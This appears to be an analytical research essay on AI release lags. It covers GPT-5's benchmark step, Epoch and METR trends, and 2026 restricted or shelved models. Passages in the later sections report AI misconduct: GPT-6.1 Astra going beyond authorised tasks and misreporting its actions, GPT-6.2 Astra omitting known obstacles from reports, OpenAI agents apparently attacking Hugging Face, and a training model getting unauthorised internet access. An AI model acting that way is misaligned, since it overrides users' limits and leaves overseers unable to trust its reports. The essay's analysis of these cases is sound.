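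Someone who moved straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 got eight times the improvement that an o3 user got. The o3 user may hardly have noticed a difference, and the measurement is uncertain at that scale. The 90% interval for o3-pro runs up to 151.3, so we can't be sure that GPT-5 was better than o3-pro.

Ten successive records, including GPT-5's, divided the gain since GPT-4 into steps averaging 2.4 points. In the July 2026 edition, Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 125.8, for a total gain of 24.2 points. Twelve records in that edition divided the gain into steps of about 2.0 points, and GPT-5 scored 2.0 points above o3-pro. Both editions show the same pattern of small steps. With the method it adopted in November 2026, Epoch AI still fixes GPT-5 at 150, so only a new score for GPT-4 could change the total. GPT-4's score is less certain than GPT-5's, and its 90% interval in the September edition implies a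 total gain of anywhere from 20 to 29 points.

GPT-5 improved on o3-pro by about as much as expected for the time between their releases. It came out 58 days after o3-pro. The frontier had been gaining 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, it would have gained 2.2 points in 58 days, and it gained 2.5.

These scores may overstate what ordinary ChatGPT users got. OpenAI ran its launch evaluations at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a user might experience, but the router sends most questions to the fast model. Epoch's table has no separate score for that model, but in a later generation the fast GPT-5.5 Instant scores about 15 points below GPT-5.5. If the fast model trailed GPT-5 by a similar margin in August 2025, a GPT-4o user whose questions all went to it would have gained about 5.5 points rather than 20.6. This is only a rough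 guess, but it could explain why the launch brought a large gain on benchmarks and a modest one in everyday use.

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, gives a second measurement. Epoch AI reports that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That is 5.2 doublings in about 33 months, then 4.6 in 29. The horizon doubled roughly every six months in both periods, although people remember GPT-5 as a letdown after the leap to GPT-4. On METR's revised tasks, published in January 2026 as *Time Horizon 1.1*, the horizon grew even more between GPT-4 and GPT-5, from 3.5 minutes to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings.

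### A larger model that disappointed

OpenAI had used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT as for the one before, until GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. If experiments are also counted, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

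GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to make progress by scaling up pretraining. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably hoped to call it GPT-5. The run was too large for one cluster of chips, so OpenAI had to spread it over several, as one of its engineers explains in a discussion quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

The extra pretraining did improve GPT-4.5. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate the expected gain. Those models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other, so the difference between them is mostly due to compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as tmychow's estimate.

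But GPT-4.5 scored five points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Lockwood lists GPT-4.5's price at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices for GPT-4o. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. Six weeks after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which scored within a tenth of a point of it.

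Reasoning training was a much cheaper way to improve a model than more pretraining. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could match its performance using a base model that cost only $20 million. Epoch AI also estimates that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. For GPT-4.5 in this example, tripling post-training would cost another $4 million, while tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million.

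Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't have time to apply the new training to GPT-4.5 and get the benefits of both. Larger models are slower to experiment on, the training needs large sets of good problems, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. OpenAI therefore improved a smaller model as far as it could by August. This is an inference that OpenAI has not confirmed. If it is right, a stronger GPT-5 was technically possible but did not exist yet, so OpenAI could not have been withholding it.

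### OpenAI's choices

OpenAI also made GPT-5 look like a smaller step by releasing part of the improvement early. *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025) describes the plan Altman announced in February. GPT-4.5 would be the last model without reasoning, and GPT-5 would combine the two lines of models, including o3, in one system. In April, Altman changed the plan so that OpenAI would release o3 and o4-mini separately first, because combining everything had proved harder than expected.

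If OpenAI had kept to the February plan and GPT-5 had still taken until August, o1 would have remained its best public model, and GPT-5 would have improved on it by 7.3 points. Instead, customers got 4.4 points with o3 in April, 0.4 with o3-pro in June and 2.5 with GPT-5. The change of plan made the final step about a third as large and gave customers 60% of the improvement almost four months sooner.

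The steps became smaller here because OpenAI released a model earlier than planned, which is hard to describe as rationing. But some version of o3 existed when Altman mentioned it in February, so customers waited at least two months for it. OpenAI could perhaps have released an early version sooner.

The name raised expectations that the model could not meet. In June 2025, an interviewer asked Altman whether he could tell GPT-5 from a very good GPT-4.5. He answered "Not necessarily," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"*. He said OpenAI could keep producing versions of 4.5 or decide at some point to call one of them five. He added that version numbers had been clearer when the company trained one big model after another.

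OpenAI could have called o1 "GPT-5" in December 2024 without changing any model, release date or score. People would then have compared "GPT-5" with GPT-4o and seen a gain of 13 points, and the model released in August 2025 might have been well received as GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also chose to build GPT-5 for a very large audience. About 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and all of them, including free users, got some access to the new model. OpenAI says the reasoning version outperformed o3 while producing 50–80% fewer tokens. At that rate, the same volume of output would answer two to five times as many questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5* lists a price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a small fraction of GPT-4.5's. The ECI doesn't measure cost, so it doesn't reflect this progress.

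OpenAI more likely used a router to save money than because of technical limits, since a router reserves the expensive model for questions that need it. Critics saw the router as a sign of such limits. Aiden Chaoyang He, a co-founder of the AI company TensorOpera, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that OpenAI had resorted to it because it could not train a "super-large model", but OpenAI had released a larger model five months earlier.

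### The better models OpenAI could not offer

A week after the launch, Altman and other OpenAI executives had an on-the-record dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco. In *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, Roytburg (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had better models but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity". Her report draws partly on The Verge's, whose reporter attended the dinner. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), another first-hand account, confirms that OpenAI was short of computing capacity but does not mention the better models.

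The shortage was probably real. Altman had warned of "capacity crunches" on 2 August, five days before the launch, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman hints at ChatGPT-5 delays and posts about ‘capacity crunches’* (2025), so he did not invent the excuse after the bad reviews. Axios reports that developer traffic doubled within 48 hours of the launch, and a passage from The Verge, reproduced by OODA Loop, quotes Altman as saying, "We're out of GPUs" (AI chips).

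OpenAI still had some choice in how it used its chips. Altman announced that week that paying ChatGPT users would come first and would get more total use than before GPT-5, The Stack reports. Developers would come next, up to the capacity OpenAI had already promised them. Research also needed chips, and according to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving customers or final training runs.

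A shortage can explain why OpenAI did not give a better model to hundreds of millions of people. It doesn't explain as well why OpenAI offered the model to nobody, because the company could have sold it to a few customers at a high price, as it had with GPT-4.5. But the better models may not have been finished products. Altman did not name them, though one may have been the experimental Olympiad model that OpenAI had announced a month earlier. Without knowing which models he meant, we can't say whether they met the strict definition of portioning.

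Later releases suggest how far ahead those models could have been. OpenAI's best public score rose from 150.0 in August to 155.1 in December, when it released GPT-5.2 Pro. This rise almost exactly matched the existing trend. If the better models from August, or improved versions of them, were public by December, they had been at most about five points ahead of GPT-5. If OpenAI had been holding back much better models, releasing them would probably have produced a burst of progress, unless the company released them slowly or kept them for itself.

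There is little direct evidence on dates. GPT-5's known lag of 28 days is too short to suggest an unusual delay, but the actual lag may have been longer.

### Slowing technology or many releases

David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that "the improvements are slowing down." Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, had argued in February that simply adding data and compute had failed to produce GPT-5. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues instead that people's expectations created the story of a slowdown.

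GPT-4.5 supports part of Marcus's argument. OpenAI made its pretraining run ten times larger, but it could not sell the resulting model cheaply, and its own reasoning models had already beaten it. GPT-5 then used a smaller pretraining run. People who expected each generation to come from a hundredfold increase in compute were right to notice that these increases had stopped.

Capability grew slowly for a time, but that period ended well before GPT-5. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the frontier rose by 3.8 points in fifteen months, or 3 points a year. From then until GPT-5, it rose by 20 points in under fourteen months, or nearly 18 a year. Even if GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its interval, growth was more than twice as fast in the second period. There was good evidence in early 2024 that progress had slowed, but that claim was out of date by August 2025.

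Most of the gain came from reasoning training, and OpenAI had already released that gain in the intermediate models o1 and o3, so few people noticed the acceleration. Krietzberg himself lists the models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and adds that competition had pushed companies to release smaller upgrades more often.

The evidence that the technology itself is slowing is strongest for everyday conversation. Altman rejected the idea that progress had hit a wall, but told the reporters that models had "already saturated the chat use case" and would not get much better at it. Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft emails may therefore have seen little improvement since GPT-4, and would have seen little even if OpenAI had released all its improvements at once.

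### If OpenAI had released nothing in between

Suppose OpenAI had done the same research on the same dates but released nothing between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5. Its customers would have seen one step of 23.8 points. The rate of progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would still have been 9.9 points a year, because the two models and their release dates would be the same.

This more dramatic release would have left customers using worse models for longer. In the eleven months between the first reasoning models and GPT-5, OpenAI's best public model was on average 16 points better than GPT-4, and customers would have gone without all of that improvement.

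If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, its own customers could have seen a leap, but people who followed the whole industry would have seen a much smaller one. By July 2025, the best model from any other company was xAI's Grok 4, which scored 146.9. If rivals had still released the same models, GPT-5 would have set a record by only 3.1 points, barely more than the 2.5 by which it beat o3-pro.

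This assumes that the rivals didn't need OpenAI's releases, although o1 had shown them that reasoning training worked. At the other extreme, if no rival had discovered the method by August 2025, GPT-5 would have been 14 points ahead of the best model from another company, which scored 135.8 and comes from Epoch's series of record-setting models without reasoning. The true margin is probably closer to the earlier, smaller figure, since other laboratories were also working on reinforcement learning and would not all have missed the method for a year.

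### Step size and rate

GPT-5 was a small step over OpenAI's previous best model because it came out only 58 days later. This explanation deserves high confidence because the step was close to what the trend predicted for that interval, and it would have been nearly ten times as large if OpenAI had skipped the intermediate models. OpenAI's strategy did affect the size of the step, mainly through its decision to release o3 in April.

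It is much less certain that OpenAI had nothing substantially better to sell in August 2025. Altman said the company had better models, and his explanation for not releasing them fits the evidence of a chip shortage, but nobody outside the company has dated or tested them. Later scores can at most make it unlikely that OpenAI was withholding far more capable models.

The rate of progress was not falling when GPT-5 came out. We can be fairly confident of this for mathematics, programming and other work that benchmarks cover well, because both the ECI and METR's time horizon support it. The frontier gained another 12.5 points in the ten months after GPT-5, which would be hard to explain if the technology had been close to its limits. For writing and conversation, the evidence is weaker, and Altman's own remark counts against the claim. The public scores don't show whether OpenAI's internal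 models were improving faster than its public ones.

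## Worked example: restricted and shelved models in 2026

In 2026, several AI labs announced models that most people could not use, and some gave dates and reasons. These cases give more direct evidence about release strategy than GPT-5 did, because the labs themselves say the stronger models existed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of its decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. On 7 April, Anthropic published the system card and gave the model to a small group of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The public had to wait until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

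| Stage | Date | Days since internal use began | Points gained in that time at 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of an early version | 24 February | 0 | – |
| Access for selected partners | 7 April | 42 | 1.7 |
| General release of Fable 5 | 9 June | 105 | 4.3 |

If the version Anthropic's staff had in February was below Fable 5's level, the release lag was shorter than 105 days. Anthropic also spent part of the first 42 days finishing the model, since it ran most of its published tests on a final version. The other 63 days came after that version existed, so they need another explanation.

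Anthropic says it restricted the model "largely" because of its hacking ability, which would help attackers as well as defenders. It wanted to learn from the model while developing safeguards for later models that it would sell to everyone. Partners' early access resembles the head start for defenders that Landolt and colleagues modelled.

Restricting the model fits the strict definition of portioning only if Anthropic's written policy is its whole safety standard. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own written rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require the restriction, and it judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low. It could therefore have sold the model under that policy, but its leaders judged the hacking risk too high.

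Anthropic later built extra safeguards for the Fable models it sold to everyone, which fits the safety explanation. It would have had less reason to do so if the warning had been only advertising.

Anthropic benefited from having the model first. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy internal use for coding, generating data and other tasks. In a survey, staff reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold. But staff could have kept using the model after a general release, so this benefit doesn't explain why Anthropic withheld it.

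Outsiders can check the model's capability better than its dates. METR and Epoch AI both tested it before the April release, but Anthropic is the only source for the date of its first internal use.

### A leap or a point on the trend

Anthropic described Mythos Preview's benchmark scores as "a striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6. The gains on Anthropic's own research tasks were more mixed. In one task, models try to speed up the training of a language model. Mythos Preview achieved an average speed-up of 52 times, compared with 34 for Opus 4.6 and 17 for Opus 4.5, so the step between the two Opus models was proportionally larger. On a task that involves controlling a four-legged robot, the score rose from 21 for Opus 4.6 to 31 for Mythos Preview, after hardly changing between the two Opus models.

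For an overall measure, Anthropic made its own version of the ECI by combining Epoch's public data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, placing about 300 models on one scale. The scores can't be compared with Epoch's. Anthropic then selected those of its models that had each improved on its previous best, and fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first measures how much progress sped up.

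The answer depends on where the second line starts. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the starting point and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

A single jump could produce a wide range like this. Suppose a laboratory releases models at equal intervals and each gains one point, until the last gains 4.3. If the second line starts at the model just before the jump, the ratio is 4.3. Starting one model earlier gives about 2.65, and two models earlier about 2. If the last three steps had all been equally fast, the ratio would instead be highest for the earliest starting point and lower for later ones, because a later start puts some of the fast steps in the first line. We therefore can't tell from the range alone whether Anthropic made one jump or sped up over several models.

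Anthropic lists several weaknesses in the analysis. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change its score, and the line passes through only a few models. Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index using only the data available at each earlier launch, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. Anthropic did not know whether the faster trend would continue, but METR's November assessment found fast progress in its later internal models.

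Anthropic also argues that AI assistance did not cause the speed-up. In interviews, staff who made the main advances said they had done so without much help from AI. Any help would have come from earlier, weaker models. Anthropic estimates that even a fourfold gain in individual productivity would less than double the pace of research, because experiments also need chips. When it followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries, it found that the contributions were smaller than staff had first thought, or different. The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic says they are also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are secret. If the account is right, the jump came from an uneven advance in human research, not from saved-up improvements.

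Gary Marcus replied that the model was close to the ECI trend. Both descriptions can be right, because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own previous best model, while the ECI trend follows the best model from any company. Anthropic may have been catching up with other companies.

How far a model is above the trend also depends on the date used. Fable 5 scored 162.5, and Anthropic released it on 9 June, when Epoch's September trend line was at about 162.0. If Mythos Preview already performed at that level on 7 April, it was 2.9 points above the line for that day. On 24 February, the same score would have been 4.5 points above the line. But the 90% interval for Fable 5 starts at 159.3, slightly below the line's value for 7 April, so the public data can't rule out Marcus's view.

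### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, then released it with one set of skills restricted. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it had spent several weeks strengthening protections against misuse of the model and unauthorised actions by it. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has designated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its safety rules.

The rollout began on 3 September. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that a limited number of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT subscribers were to follow within days. OpenAI had not announced access for free users. The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity work, which OpenAI at first allowed only for a small group of testers.

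Each capability therefore has its own release lag. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cybersecurity skills. The lag for Astra's general abilities was at least 27 days, or about one ECI point at the usual rate. For ordinary customers, the lag for its most advanced security skills was still growing after the launch.

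OpenAI can point to improved safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. These results show that OpenAI released a safer product, but they don't show how much of the improvement needed the extra weeks, because the tests didn't compare Astra before and after the delay.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research. Their tests of the model's behaviour can help outsiders judge whether it was safe to release in September, but they can't show whether OpenAI could have released it safely in August.

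The delay did not leave a visible mark on Astra's ECI score, which was close to the existing trend.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had a successor ready for testing by September. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong commentary from that month, noted that GPT-6.1 already existed. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and was expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved the release.

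Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. The model was less lazy than earlier ones, but the persistence that made it more useful may have made it more likely to go beyond what users had authorised.

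InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better and handled long tasks better than its predecessors, but misreported its own actions more often. OpenAI planned to keep the model's base and train new GPT-6 models from it, so shelving the release did not force the company to restart its research.

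OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model. Before its successor arrived, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding benchmarks, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). If OpenAI had been rationing its progress for profit, it would probably have released more by then.

OpenAI also seems to have sold a cheaper model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 Sol keeps GPT-6.1 Sol's prices. OpenAI therefore withheld the strongest 6.1 model but not the whole generation.

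The main difficulty for the safety explanation comes from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most behaviour tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have had better safeguards around it. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or accepted more of it.

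### The training pauses of August and September

Training pauses and release delays both make customers wait, but they have opposite effects on unreleased capability. A training pause slows the internal frontier, so unreleased capability shrinks if the company keeps releasing models during the pause. A release delay holds back only the public frontier, so unreleased capability grows as research continues. Customers notice a delay immediately but may not notice a pause until the release lag has passed.

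OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, while smaller runs continued under stricter controls. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products also continued. Some of the paused training was for Astra, so the pause probably helped delay its release.

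The second pause began in late September, after a model in training got limited internet access that it should not have had. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, while the Press Trust of India's September report gives 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. If the pause began no earlier than 20 September, it lasted at most 11 days.

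Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October and said it would keep its most advanced models off the internet during training until it had better safeguards. In mid-November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) still described the restart as recent, perhaps because OpenAI had announced it late.

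InfoCity reports that the September pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved that model a few days after announcing the pause, but the two decisions were separate.

Both pauses were too short to show up clearly in capability scores. If scores rise by 15 points a year, stopping all research for 25 days would reduce the gain by about one point, and OpenAI did not stop all research. The hold on the largest run may have had a greater effect. It lasted at most 39 days, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. At the same rate, scores would rise by 1.6 points in 39 days.

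The new monitoring could slow research by more than either pause. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. If it covered all of a laboratory's work, the same chips would do one-sixth less research. With frontier training compute growing fivefold a year, that would equal about six weeks of lost growth. The real loss is smaller because monitoring covers only some of the work.

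OpenAI also paused internal access to one model in July, which is different from pausing training. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the model's ability to work on a problem for a long time gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. During the pause, the capability still existed, but even OpenAI's staff could not use it normally. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company had restored limited access by 22 July.

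### Results from models the public cannot use

OpenAI had used that long-running model for mathematics, including work that the company says disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. On 6 October, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). It is unclear whether this was the same model.

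Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so outsiders can verify those results without trusting OpenAI. The company warns that the other results may contain errors. Even when a proof is correct, outsiders can't tell from it how many attempts failed, how much computing it took, or how much staff helped. They also can't tell why customers can't use the model, which may be unsafe, too expensive to run for ordinary customers, or still unfinished.

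Model size does not explain every case. OpenAI says the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A model of that size should be affordable to serve for ordinary questions, and Standart reports that OpenAI never intended to release it, so a shortage of chips is a weak explanation for keeping it internal.

We know even less about Meta's delay. In September, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was discussing whether the industry needed to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful. To check his account, outsiders would need the date the model was ready and results from before and after the safety work.

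The mathematics manuscripts and the Mythos Preview system card support the expectation that published results can reveal a capability few people can use. OpenAI's launch material for Astra is a smaller example, because its main cybersecurity scores came from a special-access version, not the standard product.

This can distort measurements of public progress. A chart that dates Mythos Preview to 7 April puts its capability on the public frontier 63 days before Fable 5 came out. The results are still useful for dating the internal frontier.

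### Whether withholding enlarged the next step

Holding back a model might make the next public step larger, because customers then receive two improvements at once. This fits what happened when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its customers went straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra after 75 days, a gain of about five points on Artificial Analysis's index. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October with half of that gain, they would have seen two steps of about 2.5 points.

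The new model also cost less to use, averaging $4.00 per task in Artificial Analysis's measurements, down from $6.24. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the index, three points below Claude Fable 5.2, so OpenAI's larger step did not raise the highest score among publicly available models.

Claude Mythos Preview shows the opposite effect. If it already performed at Fable 5's level in April, releasing it to everyone on 7 April would have raised the ECI record, then held by GPT-5.4 Pro, by 3.9 points, the largest step since the first reasoning models. Instead, OpenAI raised the record by 3.2 points with GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and Fable 5 later added only 0.8. On that assumption, Anthropic's delay made the industry's progress look smoother because OpenAI released an intermediate model first.

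Anthropic's customers still saw a large step. Epoch's September edition implies that Fable 5 scored roughly four to five points above Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier. The step would probably have been larger if Anthropic had released no Opus models while withholding Mythos Preview.

When a company withholds a model, its next release tends to be a larger step if it releases nothing in the meantime, but can be a smaller one if it keeps selling improved but weaker models. Outsiders would see the same small steps if the company were portioning out its progress, so the reasons for the delay matter more than the size of the steps.

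### Which cause fits each case

None of these cases clearly meets the strict definition of portioning, though the evidence for a safety limit varies.

| Case | Best-supported explanation | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | A large technical advance, then a safety limit on release | Signs that the safeguards were ready long before June |
| GPT-6 Astra | A safety limit, partly through slower development | Signs that the extra weeks changed little |
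| GPT-6.1 Astra | A safety limit, with less outside evidence | Its results on the tests that OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Meta's Muse model | Undecided | Dated tests from before and after the delay |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Undecided | Its running cost and safety results |

Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to portioning. Anthropic's written policy allowed its release, and the company launched weaker models while its staff used the stronger one. Safety is still the more convincing explanation, because Anthropic stated its reason at the time, outsiders confirmed the dangerous skill, and later public models came with extra safeguards.

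A chip shortage is not the main documented cause in any of the five cases. It could have contributed to Anthropic's decision, since the company said only that the decision was largely about cybersecurity. A shortage also remains a possible cause in the case of the mathematics model.

These cases are also a biased sample, because companies publicise safety motives more readily than commercial ones. They show that safety limits can explain some large gaps between internal and public models, but they can't show how often companies quietly hold back smaller improvements.
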